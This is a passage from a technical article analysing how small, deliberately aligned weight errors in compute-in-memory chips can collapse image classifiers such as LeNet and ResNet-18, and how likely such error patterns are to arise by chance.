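The 4-bit networks show how small the harmful errors are. A 4-bit weight has 15 steps between zero and full scale, so one step is about 0.067 and the bound of 0.03 is less than half a step. Rounding to the nearest step can move a weight by up to about 0.033, slightly more than the bound, yet the rounded LeNet still classifies 99.12% of the digits correctly. The errors found by the search do much more damage because of their directions.

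### Inside the damaged LeNet

Yan and colleagues examined one damaged network in detail, the LeNet that mistakes most digits for 1s. For each of the digits 0, 2, 3 and 6, the fraction it classifies as 1s rounds to 1.0. Its predictions for the other digits are more mixed, with about four in ten 7s and two in ten 8s classified as 3s, and about one in ten 4s classified as 7s.

The damaged network is also more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Its confidence in an answer is the highest probability that the softmax function assigns to any of the ten digits. An undamaged LeNet's confidence is nearly always close to 1. The damaged one's averages 0.90 on the images it gets wrong and 0.47 on those it gets right. Many systems accept high-confidence answers and pass the rest to a person or a backup. With this chip, such a system would tend to accept the wrong answers and pass on the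 correct ones.

The network's confidence in its wrong answers is probably a side effect of the search, because the margin function gives no reward for making the network more certain of a wrong answer. To change the answer on the most resistant images, the search has to raise the score for "1" a long way, which pushes the easier images far past the point where their answers change. The images that the network still gets right are those the search was still working on when it stopped, which would explain why the network's confidence on them is low.

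In the journal version, Yan and colleagues report that 65% of the weights in this LeNet either keep their intended value or are off by the full 0.03. Their layer-by-layer chart shows that no layer has more than about half of its weights changed. If both charts count changes in the same way, at least half of all the weights are untouched, at most 15% are at the limit, and about a third are in between. The collapse therefore does not seem to require every weight to be off by as much as the device allows.

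The search changed a larger share of the weights in the two convolutional layers and the last layer than in the two layers between them. Yan and colleagues suggest that the weights in those three layers have more influence on accuracy. This is plausible, because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, and the last layer's weights directly affect the output scores.

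Changing a weight that LWC left alone could still reduce accuracy, however. Further changes are unnecessary once the images are misclassified, and a different search could reach a similar accuracy with a different set of errors. F-LWC, for instance, changes every weight whose gradient is not zero. LeNet is also the smallest of the six networks and kept the most accuracy, so the larger networks may fail in other ways.

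### How the damage depends on the bound

Stricter write-verify would reduce the bound, so Yan and colleagues repeated the search at smaller bounds, using networks with ordinary training. They looked for the largest bound at which accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points. The accuracies are averages over three networks, so the starting values differ slightly from those in the first table.

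| Network and images | Accuracy without errors (%) | Largest bound with a loss of at most 5 points | Worst accuracy found at that bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12 | 0.009 | 97.31 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.47 | 0.003 | 82.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.60 | 0.005 | 92.11 |

These bounds are about a tenth to a third of the 0.03 used in the main experiment. ResNet-18 has no usable bound on Tiny ImageNet. Even at 0.001, its worst-case accuracy is below 20%, compared with 65% without errors, and Yan and colleagues consider smaller bounds impractical.

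ConvNet's accuracy collapses well before the bound reaches 0.03. The journal version reports accuracies of 12.20% at a bound of 0.01, 3.34% at 0.02, 1.51% at 0.03 and 0.68% at 0.04. The paper labels these rows 0.10 to 0.40 and calls them device variation, but the third value is identical to the F-LWC result at 0.03, so the labels are probably ten times the bound. Accuracy was 82.01% at 0.003, so most of the loss occurs between 0.003 and 0.01. Halving the error of a chip that meets the 0.03 bound would therefore barely improve ConvNet's worst-case accuracy.

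The smaller bounds also test the claim about depth more fairly. ResNet-18 tolerates a larger bound than ConvNet on the same images, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The task seems to matter more than depth. The same ResNet-18 design withstands errors of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but fails at 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. More classes mean more wrong answers that can score higher than the right one, and a network that is right only 65% of the time probably has small margins on many images even without weight errors.

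At a bound of 0.003, ConvNet would need every device to hold its value to within 0.3% of its range. The phase-change prototype from IBM Research described earlier worked with a tolerance of 1%, which is close to what LeNet needs but more than three times what ConvNet would allow. A device that reliably holds its value to within 0.3% could store more than 160 distinct levels, enough for seven bits, but here it would store only two bits. Yan and colleagues say that programming devices to these bounds would take an extremely long time, but they don't give figures.

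Even these bounds may be too loose, because a search can miss the most harmful pattern of weight errors. A designer can use the results to reject a bound as too loose, but not to guarantee that a tighter one is safe.

### Has anyone replicated the result?

All of these results come from simulations in which Yan and colleagues altered the weights in software and ran images through the altered network. They did not program the harmful errors into a physical chip, where the converters, read noise and drift would also affect the output. The networks are also all old image classifiers (LeNet from 1998, VGG-16 from 2014 and ResNet-18 from 2015).

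The device-bounded results also come from a single research group at the University of Notre Dame. The group's March 2026 overview (Qin et al.) repeats the finding that the worst-case error approaches 100%, but it contains no new experiments. No independent replication appears to exist as of December 2026.

The closest independent evidence predates the experiment and comes from Tsai and colleagues, who ran weight PGD on their own networks in 2021. They limited how much each weight could change but did not model a memory device. An ordinary four-layer digit classifier kept 70.32% accuracy at a limit of 0.001, 19.01% at 0.005 and 9.74% at 0.008. A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 fell from 58.73% to 13.08% at 0.001, and to 10% by 0.0019.

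The digit classifier's accuracy was 9.74% at limits of 0.008 and 0.01, and 8.92% at 0.02. These are the shares of 8s and 5s in the MNIST test set, where 974 of the 10,000 images are 8s and 892 are 5s. The classifier was therefore almost certainly labeling every image "8" at the first two limits and "5" at 0.02. Weight PGD produced the same collapse to one constant answer in the experiments of Yan and colleagues.

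Tsai and colleagues' networks appear even more fragile than LeNet, which lost less than 2 points of accuracy at 0.009. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, though, because Tsai and colleagues' limits apply to the weights as trained, without reference to a device's range. Their results support the general finding that small, deliberately chosen weight errors can ruin an image classifier, but do not confirm how much accuracy a network keeps at a particular device error.

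Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021) applied adversarial methods to compute-in-memory hardware a year before Yan and colleagues, in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, but used them to train more tolerant networks. Roy and colleagues also ran an independent search, but they varied the physical settings of optical hardware rather than the individual weights.

### Would language models collapse too?

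Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, often have billions of weights, far more than these image classifiers. No one seems to have published a worst-case search on a transformer with a limit derived from memory devices.

Researchers test transformers on simulated compute-in-memory (CiM) hardware, but they draw the errors from a statistical model. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) covers language models as well as ResNets, and reports that many unmodified models collapse even under such modelled errors in the devices and converters. *ABNAT* (2026) studies how noise in the weights disturbs attention, which a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to each other.

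The closest result for language models comes from work on fine-tuning rather than hardware. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model, which each have roughly 7 or 8 billion weights. They tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests.

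The models were stable under small random changes to their weights. Qwen2.5-7B's scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed exactly the same until the typical change per weight exceeded 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a typical change of 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Larger models in the same family withstood larger random changes.

Chen and colleagues then used gradients to search for the most harmful direction in which to change the weights, rescaling the change to the same overall size after every step. All three models lost all four abilities at the smallest change tested. As with the image classifiers, tolerating random errors did not mean the models could tolerate deliberately chosen ones.

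But their search had more freedom than a device bound allows. It limited only the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If each of d weights changes by an amount a, the overall size is a × √d. With 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so the same overall limit would also allow a single weight to change by about 84,000 times a. A limit of a on every weight rules out such concentrated changes. The language models might therefore keep their accuracy under a device-bounded search with the same overall size, but only an experiment that limits the change to each weight could settle this.

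Accuracy on single answers may also be too narrow a measure for language models. When an image classifier gets one image wrong, the mistake does not affect its answer for the next. Most language models, however, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each token on those before it. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) points out that a weight error can change one token, which then stays in the text and influences everything that follows. According to the paper, the effect of hardware errors on this process is less well understood than their effect on classification.

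## Why do many small errors add up to a collapse?

A single weight error of 0.03 barely changes what a network computes. But each layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, each with its own error. The effect on the total depends mostly on whether these errors have the same sign.

### Errors in one weighted sum

If a crossbar column has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight is too high by 0.03, the column's sum is too high by 1,000 × 0.03 = 30.

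If the errors are instead random, uniformly distributed between −0.03 and 0.03, each has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3, or about 0.017. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √1,000, or about 32, times as large. The sum is typically off by about 0.55, less than a fiftieth of 30.

The gap widens as a layer gets more inputs, because the shift from aligned errors grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the shift from random errors grows with its square root. With 4,608 inputs, as in the widest layers of ResNet-18, aligned errors shift the sum by 138 and random errors shift it by about 1.2.

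Tsai and colleagues show that weight errors of at most ε each can shift a weighted sum by no more than ε × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. The shift reaches this limit when every error is as large as allowed and has the same sign as its input.

### From one sum to the whole network

The same reasoning applies to the loss of a whole network, with gradients in place of inputs. If gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and Δᵢ is its error, then for small errors

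change in loss ≈ g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + gₙΔₙ.

In the most harmful pattern, every error is at its limit, th_g, and has the same sign as its weight's gradient. The loss then rises by th_g × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), where g₁ to gₙ are the gradients. This is why weight PGD and F-LWC need only the signs of the gradients.

Uniform random errors change the loss with a standard deviation of (th_g/√3) × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²). If all the gradients had the same size, the worst pattern of errors would raise the loss by √(3n) times this standard deviation, which is about 560 times for LeNet's 105,000 weights and 5,700 times for ResNet-18's 11 million. Real gradients vary in size, which makes the ratio smaller.

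The same contrast appears in a real network. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much shifting the weights of a ResNet-18 during training raised its loss. At every stage of training, small shifts along the gradient raised the loss much more than large random shifts did.

The formula has a weakness, however. Training stops near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) includes the next term of the expansion:

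change in loss ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The term gᵀΔ is the sum above in compact form, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves. At a minimum of the loss, gᵀΔ is zero, so only the curvature term remains. Random errors then raise the loss in proportion to the average curvature over all directions, while a chosen pattern can follow the most sharply curved direction. Within the same bound, a chosen pattern can raise the loss by up to 3 × (largest curvature ÷ average curvature) times as much as uniform random errors do on average.

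The gradient also stops being negligible once the weights have moved a little, and the searches recalculate it after each step. LWC and F-LWC have a further advantage because they lower the margins, which training did not minimise. Scaling down the last layer would shrink every margin, so the gradient of the sum of the margins cannot be zero while the network classifies some images correctly.

The results of Yan and colleagues partly fit the first-order approximation. F-LWC remained reasonably accurate with fewer, larger steps, which suggests that the gradient signs do not change much along the way. But the formula predicts that every weight with a nonzero gradient should reach its limit, whereas LWC left many of LeNet's weights unchanged, probably because the collapse did not require changing them.

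### Why one pattern harms so many images

If an error pattern had to match the inputs of each image separately, it might ruin one answer and leave the next intact.

The same small weight errors can harm many images at once because most layers take their inputs from ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. Raising all the weights that feed a neuron (a unit that computes a weighted sum) therefore raises its sum for every image.

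Suppose the last layer of a digit classifier has 100 inputs that average 1. If every weight feeding the score for "1" is too high by 0.03 and every weight feeding the other scores is too low by 0.03, the score for "1" rises by 3 and the others fall by 3, so "1" gains 6 points on every other digit. In the earlier example of an image of a 7, the score for "7" led the score for "1" by only 2.1, so the network would misread the image as a 1. Random errors would change that lead by only about 0.25.

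Tsai and colleagues prove that errors in the last layer alone can change the gap between two classes' scores by at most 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs. The pattern in the example reaches this limit for every image without using information about individual images.

Such a crude pattern would explain why the damaged LeNet outputs "1" so often, but not why it also misclassifies most of the real 1s, since the pattern raises the score for "1" on those images too. To push accuracy below chance, a search also has to exploit differences between images, which it can do with errors in the earlier layers.

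### How errors pass through the layers

Errors in an early layer change the inputs of every later one. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with a three-layer network in which only the first layer has weight errors:

1. Each sum in the first layer is off by at most ε × S, where S is the sum of the absolute inputs. ReLU can't enlarge this error.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies the errors it receives by its weights and adds them up. The result is at most ε × S × R, where R is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron in that layer.
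3. The gap between two classes depends on the difference between their weights in the last layer. If the absolute differences add up to D, the gap changes by at most ε × S × R × D.

With S = 100, R = 10 and D = 5, an error of 0.001 per weight could change the gap by up to 5 points. Each additional layer between the first and the last multiplies this limit by its own R.

Tsai and colleagues extend the calculation to errors in all layers. Each layer then contributes its own term, multiplied by the factors of the layers after it. Errors in early layers can also increase the inputs to later layers, so the calculation uses the largest inputs the errors could produce. The paper's general definition of a layer's contribution adds up the weights leaving each neuron, but it should add up those entering it, as the proof does.

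If the correct class leads every other class by more than the calculated limit, no error pattern within the bound can make the network misclassify the image. No search for harmful error patterns can provide this guarantee.

For a trained network, though, the limit is usually far too pessimistic, because trained networks rarely meet the conditions under which errors could reach it. In Tsai and colleagues' example, all the last-layer weights would have to be positive, those of one class would all have to exceed those of the other, and every neuron in the second layer would need the same sum of absolute weights.

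The gap between the limit and the actual error grows quickly with depth. Suppose 100 neurons feed another 100, and all the weights are 0.1 in size with random signs, so R is 10. Errors from the first group can grow tenfold in one neuron of the second if their signs match the signs of that neuron's weights. The same errors mostly cancel in the other 99 neurons, which have different weights, but the calculation assumes that every neuron receives the errors that are worst for it.

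A layer's spectral norm avoids this assumption. It is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the size of a list of inputs, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For the random layer in the example it is about 2, so errors could grow by a factor of 32 over five such layers, compared with 100,000 by the other measure. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) connects the product of the layers' spectral norms to how much random weight noise a network can tolerate. In its experiments, networks with a lower product tolerated more noise.

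### Are deeper networks more fragile?

The effect of depth on a network's fragility depends on the weights. In the layer-by-layer calculation, each additional layer brings its own errors and multiplies the earlier ones by another factor, which seems to support the claim by Yan and colleagues that depth makes networks more fragile. But that factor can be small, because a layer that shrinks the signals passing through it also shrinks the errors they carry.

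The comparisons behind the claim do not isolate depth. ConvNet and ResNet-18 also differ in width, total size and bits per weight. ResNet-18 has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which changes how errors spread. The ImageNet comparison is between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which have almost the same depth (18 and 16 layers of weights) but very different sizes (about 11 million and 138 million weights).

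Yan and colleagues warn that ResNets are more fragile. If so, the cause could be their shortcut connections instead of their depth, and the same few comparisons can't show which.

In other results, however, shallower networks were more fragile. On CIFAR-10, ConvNet needed a tighter bound than the deeper ResNet-18. With random errors, ConvNet's worst simulated chip lost 25 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 6 for ResNet-18. The five-layer network of Tsai and colleagues collapsed at a fifth of the bound that ResNet-18 withstood on the same images, though the two groups may have scaled their weights differently.

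Depth may still matter when everything else is equal. Researchers could test this by training networks that differ only in the number of layers and comparing the largest bound on weight error that each one tolerates. They would need to state each bound relative to the size of the network's weights, because the same error can be small for the weights in one layer and large for those in another.

### How small is 0.03?

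How small the bound is depends on the size of a typical weight, which we can roughly estimate from the weights' values before training. Under He initialisation, a common rule for ReLU networks, a layer with n inputs per neuron starts with random weights whose standard deviation is √(2/n). For 4,608 inputs, this is about 0.021.

If the bound of 0.03 applied directly to such weights, the allowed error would be larger than a typical weight and about 85% of the weights could change sign, so it would be hard to call these errors small.

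The device model suggests a milder reading, in which 0.03 is a fraction of the largest weight. The layer has about 2.4 million weights. If they follow a bell curve centered on zero, the largest is usually about five standard deviations from zero, so a typical weight is about a fifth of the largest. An error of 3% of the largest weight is then about 15% of a typical one, and about 12% of the weights could change sign.

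Yan and colleagues write that each weight changes by at most 0.03, but they don't explain how they scaled the weights. The table compares the two readings of this limit for one neuron in this layer, with inputs of size 1 and weights at their starting values. Without errors, the neuron's sum is typically about 1.4.

| | 0.03 applied directly | 3% of the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error relative to a typical weight | 144% | 15% |
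| Shift in the sum from aligned errors | 138 | about 15 |
| Typical shift from uniform random errors | 1.2 | about 0.12 |

Aligned errors add up to about 100 times the normal sum under the first reading and about 10 times under the second. Random errors add up to nearly the normal sum under the first reading and less than a tenth of it under the second.

The Monte Carlo results therefore support the second reading. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still almost 89% in the worst of 100,000 runs, which would be surprising if random errors nearly matched the signal in its widest layers. Jacobson and colleagues scaled their noise to the largest weight in each filter (the set of weights behind one output channel), since a chip has to fit the weights into a fixed range of conductances. Noise with a standard deviation of 2% of that weight lowered their ResNet-18's accuracy by only about 2 points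 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Neither result establishes how Yan and colleagues scaled their weights.

Training also changes the weights, and papers on worst-case errors rarely report the resulting distribution. Tsai and colleagues do describe it for their four-layer digit classifier. The weights in each layer centre near zero, and their spread is generally wider in later layers.

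The initialization rule would produce the same pattern. This classifier's first layer has 784 inputs and its last has 32, so the rule gives their initial weights standard deviations of about 0.05 and 0.25. If training left the weights near that size, the limit of 0.005 at which accuracy fell to 19% was about a tenth of a typical weight in the first layer and a fiftieth in the last. A single limit for all layers can allow much larger errors, relative to the weights, in one layer than in another.

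### Adversarial images and sharp minima

Aligned errors also explain much of why adversarial images work. Small changes to the inputs of a weighted sum add up when each change has the same sign as its weight, just as small weight errors add up when each has the same sign as its input. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that the two are interchangeable in a linear model, where raising an input by 3% has the same effect as raising its weight by 3%.

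The equivalence does not hold in a network with several layers, because a change to an image enters only at the first layer, while weight errors enter at every layer. Weight errors can also alter many more values, since ResNet-18 has 11 million weights and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers.

Researchers often describe sensitivity to weight changes in terms of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) distinguishes average-case sharpness, measured with random weight changes, from worst-case sharpness, measured with changes chosen to raise the loss. Monte Carlo runs differ from a worst-case search in much the same way. If a sharpness measure that takes little compute could predict worst-case accuracy, it could replace the search.

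Some evidence links a network's curvature to its sensitivity to small errors. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) compares two versions of a network that classifies jets of particles from physics experiments. The version with the lower maximum curvature was less sensitive to random noise in its inputs, and the paper reports a similar link for changes to the weights.

Walter and colleagues show why a flat loss surface can mislead. For the last layer of weights and a single image, they derive

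relative sharpness = (size of the weights)² × (sum of ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)) × (size of the inputs)²,

where ŷⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. The middle factor is 0.5 when the network is split evenly between two classes, and about 0.02 when it gives one of them 99%. High confidence therefore makes the surface look flat. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident wrong answer looks just as flat as a confident right one.

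Walter and colleagues also prove that flatness at a point protects a network only within a limited distance of that point. In their experiments, attacks on images often crossed a sharp region and ended in a large flat one where the network was confidently wrong. The damaged LeNet is also confidently wrong, although no one seems to have measured the loss surface around it.

Rescaling two layers can change a simple measure of sharpness, just as it changes the meaning of a fixed bound. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes adaptive sharpness, which avoids this by scaling the allowed change with the weights. Its usual form lets a small weight change only a little. Errors in a memory device don't shrink with the weight, so adaptive sharpness can understate the harm from errors in small weights.

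Device errors can also move the weights much further than the steps used in most measures of sharpness. Jacobson and colleagues trained networks to resist a harmful step of fixed length, measured as the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. Lengths of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked best. If the largest weight in ResNet-18 is 0.1, a 3% bound allows each weight to change by up to 0.003. Changing all 11 million weights by that amount gives a step of length about 10, more than thirty times as long.

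Training with the short step helped against small random errors, but the benefit shrank as the errors grew, and training with random noise worked better against larger ones. No published study appears to have tested whether sharpness predicts a network's accuracy under the worst errors a search can find within a device's error bound.

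## Could chance alone produce the worst pattern?

Aligned errors do far more harm than random ones, so the practical danger depends on how often errors align by chance. The research group that found the worst-case patterns has given conflicting answers about how often this happens.

### Where the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ comes from

In 2022, Yan and colleagues wrote that designers of safety-critical systems must consider worst-case performance "regardless of its likelihood". To support this, they cite two machine-learning papers, one on learning logical rules and one on certifying networks, but no safety standard. They also suggest testing the accuracy of every programmed chip, since testing only a random sample could miss a bad one.

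A year later, in *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and concluded that engineers can safely ignore it in natural environments. They called worst-case analysis impractical for judging a chip and proposed a percentile measure instead. Yan, Hu and Shi, who co-wrote both papers, returned to their first position in the journal version in December 2023, where they call it essential to consider the worst case "irrespective of its probability".

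In their March 2026 overview, Qin and colleagues warn that "rare but plausible" combinations of device errors can dominate the risk. But on the next page they write that the worst configurations may be "exceedingly rare" and make a poor engineering target.

The July 2023 paper cites the 2022 paper by Yan and colleagues as the source of the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ figure. But neither the 2022 preprint nor the published conference version gives this figure or calculates any probability for the worst case. The calculation may exist in unpublished work, but readers cannot check it.

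It is also unclear which event the figure refers to. In July 2023, Yan and colleagues described the worst case as a fall in accuracy to the level of random guessing, although the 2022 search had pushed accuracy well below that. Many more error patterns would reduce a network to guessing than would make it wrong about every image, so the two events have different probabilities.

If errors can take any value within a range, the probability of the exact worst pattern is zero. A more useful number is the chance that each error has the right sign. In the damaged LeNet, the search changed at most half of the 105,000 weights. If it changed 50,000, the chance of matching all their signs is the same as the chance of 50,000 coin tosses all landing heads, about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. Matching just 332 signs has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

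But a chip can fail without matching the worst pattern exactly, so an engineer needs an estimate that covers every pattern that does a given amount of harm.

### How rarely do independent errors line up?

When the errors are small, each weight changes the loss by its gradient times its error. If no error is larger than th_g in size, the total change is at most th_g × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where g₁, g₂, … are the gradients. Let r be the fraction of this maximum that a particular chip's errors reach. The worst pattern has r = 1, and random errors have r = 0 on average.

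Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often a sum of independent random terms strays far from its average. If each term averages zero and lies between −cᵢ and cᵢ, the chance that the sum reaches t is at most

exp(−t² / (2 × (c₁² + c₂² + …))).

Here cᵢ is th_g × |gᵢ|, and t is r times the maximum. Substituting these values gives

chance of reaching r ≤ exp(−r² × n_eff / 2),

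where n_eff = (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …).

The bound th_g cancels out. Stricter write-verify therefore makes aligned errors less harmful, but does not make alignment rarer.

The effective number of weights, n_eff, equals the actual number if all gradients are the same size and is close to 1 if one gradient is much larger than the rest. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) gives the inequalities behind these two limits and treats where n_eff falls between them as something to measure.

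In *signSGD* (2018), Bernstein, Wang and colleagues measured it to explain why training can work with only the signs of gradients. They define a gradient's density as n_eff divided by the number of weights. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and calculated the full gradient at the start of every pass through the data. The gradient stayed dense throughout training, and preliminary tests on other networks and datasets gave the same result. A finding in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also implies that n_eff grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

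If gradients follow a bell curve, their density is 2/π, or about 0.64. LeNet would then have an n_eff of about 67,000, so 60,000 is a reasonable round figure. At the same density, ResNet-18 would have an n_eff of several million.

A few very large gradients can reduce n_eff sharply. If 100 of LeNet's weights have a gradient of 1 and all the others have a gradient of 0.001, n_eff is only about 420. BERT, an early language model, may have such outliers. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) compares two training methods on it and suggests that a few unusually large entries inflate the gradients under one of them.

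The table gives the upper limit on the probability for three values of n_eff.

| Effective number of weights | r = 0.03 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 60,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹³⁰ | 10⁻¹¹⁷³ |
| 6,000,000 | 10⁻¹¹⁷³ | 10⁻¹³⁰²⁹ | 10⁻¹¹⁷²⁶⁰ |

The searches at smaller bounds show roughly how large r must be to noticeably reduce accuracy. A fully aligned pattern at a bound of 0.003 does a tenth of the first-order damage possible at 0.03, so it corresponds to r = 0.1. At 0.003, ConvNet lost 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. LeNet lost less than 2 points at 0.009, which corresponds to r = 0.3. ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet is far more sensitive, and its accuracy was below 20% at 0.001, or r = 0.03. But because it has millions of weights, even this much alignment is extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

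With 60,000 effective weights, the upper limit on the probability reaches 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at an r of about 0.09, whereas with 1,000 effective weights r would have to be 0.68. The published figure is therefore believable for a network of LeNet's size, provided the device errors are independent and average zero and many weights share the influence on the loss.

For independent errors, the true probabilities are lower still. Hoeffding's inequality allows for errors that are always at one of their two limits, whereas errors spread evenly over the range reach a large r much less often. The calculation also treats each weight's error as a single random number, but a LeNet weight uses two devices, whose errors partly cancel. Applying the inequality to the devices separately lowers the upper bound at r = 0.1 from 10⁻¹³⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁹².

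### What the linear estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only damage that grows in proportion to the errors. It omits damage caused by curvature, which affects every chip and does not depend on an unlikely pattern of errors.

The Monte Carlo results suggest that a first-order estimate can understate the harm from random errors. For errors spread evenly over the allowed range, r has a standard deviation of 1/√(3 × n_eff), or 0.0024 with 60,000 effective weights. The worst of 100,000 draws would normally have an r of about 0.01, roughly 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. If ConvNet had the same n_eff, that draw would do only as much first-order harm as a searched pattern at a bound of 0.0003. ConvNet lost 4.5 points at ten times that bound, but it lost 25 points in its worst Monte Carlo run.

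The linear formula could explain such a loss only if ConvNet had an n_eff of about 600 or less. Bernstein and colleagues' measurements suggest that curvature is the more likely cause. The 10⁻¹³⁰ figure is therefore a limit on the chance that errors line up with the gradient, and is of little use for estimating the chance that a chip will have poor accuracy.

The formula also uses the gradient at the intended weights. A search recalculates the gradient as it goes, so it can find directions that become harmful only as the weights move further. Random errors might point in such a direction without a large r.

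There may also be many harmful directions. One pattern might make a digit classifier label every image "1", and another might make it label them all "3". If there were a trillion such directions, each with a probability of at most 10⁻¹³⁰, their combined probability would still be at most 10⁻¹¹⁸. But nobody has counted the directions, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of weights. The calculation therefore suggests, but does not prove, that independent errors are very unlikely to collapse LeNet's accuracy by chance.

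### What 100,000 clean runs rule out

Simulation avoids the linear approximation, but it can rule out only failures that are common enough to appear.

Suppose each chip has probability p of being bad, meaning that its accuracy falls below some minimum. The chance that N independent runs contain no bad chip is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 100,000 runs with no bad chip, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in 100,000. At that limit, a manufacturer that sells a million chips would ship about 30 bad ones on average.

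Experiments with fewer runs rule out much less. In July 2023, Yan and colleagues wrote that existing studies generally use around 300 runs. This is enough to estimate the average accuracy, but 300 runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above 1%. They used 10,000 runs in their own evaluations, which lowers the limit to 3 in 10,000.

Adding more runs soon becomes impractical. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ would require 3 billion clean runs. At the speed of the 2022 experiments, those runs would take about 50 years for LeNet and 13,000 years for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Ordinary simulation could not test a claim that p is as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

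### How to simulate rarer failures

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes methods for estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², where plain simulation takes too much computing time. Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies this idea to random changes in a network's inputs. For weight errors, the procedure could work as follows:

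1. Draw 1,000 random error patterns and calculate the loss for each.
2. Set a level that the worst 100 patterns exceed. The probability of this step is about 0.1.
3. Copy those 100 patterns until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, following the device error model, and reject any change that takes the loss back below the level. Repeat this until the copies differ from one another.
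5. Set a higher level that the worst 100 of the new patterns exceed, and continue until the patterns meet the definition of failure.

If this takes twelve steps with a probability of 0.1 each, the failure has a probability of about 10⁻¹². With ten small changes per pattern at each step, the procedure needs about 120,000 runs through the network. On LeNet, this would take about 18 hours, slightly more than the 100,000 plain runs took. Even estimating a probability of 10⁻¹³⁰ would take only about eight days.

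But the result may be too low if the patterns don't spread out. The early steps might favour patterns that raise the loss quickly but never lead to a collapse, and miss others that raise it slowly at first but do more harm later. Running the procedure several times with different random draws would show how much the result varies, though all the runs could miss the same region.

An alternative is importance sampling, which draws errors from a distribution that makes failures more common, then counts each run for less to correct for this. An engineer could shift the average error slightly towards the pattern that LWC or F-LWC found. The 2016 paper on splitting notes that an efficient distribution is hard to construct when the failure region is complex. In a network with millions of weights, a few runs might account for nearly all of the estimate, which would make it unreliable.

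Neither Yan and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report using these methods. Either method could replace the unexplained 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with an estimate that others can check, though that estimate would still depend on the error model the computer samples from.

### Errors that move together

The simulations in all four papers treat device errors as independent, although fabrication defects can shift neighbouring devices together. The probability in the July 2023 paper therefore applies only to chips whose device errors are independent. Yan and colleagues write that their method could include other kinds of variation after some modification.

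Correlation between errors does not always make a harmful pattern more likely. Suppose groups of 64 neighbouring weights share the same error, and all gradients are the same size. If the gradients in each group have random signs, a shared error raises the loss through some weights and lowers it through others, so the limit on the probability stays about the same. If all the gradients in each group have the same sign, each group acts like a single weight. An n_eff of 60,000 then falls to about 940, and the limit at r = 0.1 rises from 10⁻¹³⁰ to about 1 in 100.

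The danger therefore depends on whether the physical causes of error follow the signs of the gradients. An error shared by a whole crossbar column might, because a column usually holds the weights feeding one neuron. For a single image, the gradient of each of these weights is its input times the gradient with respect to the neuron's sum. Inputs from ReLU are never negative, so no two of these gradients have opposite signs.

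In the earlier example of a digit classifier, the harmful pattern raised all 100 last-layer weights for "1" by 0.03 and lowered the 900 weights for the other digits by 0.03. If all 1,000 errors are independent and equally likely to be +0.03 or −0.03, the chance that any one digit's weights are all raised and the rest all lowered is about 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the 100 weights in each digit's column share a single error, the chance rises to 10 in 1,024, or about 1%.

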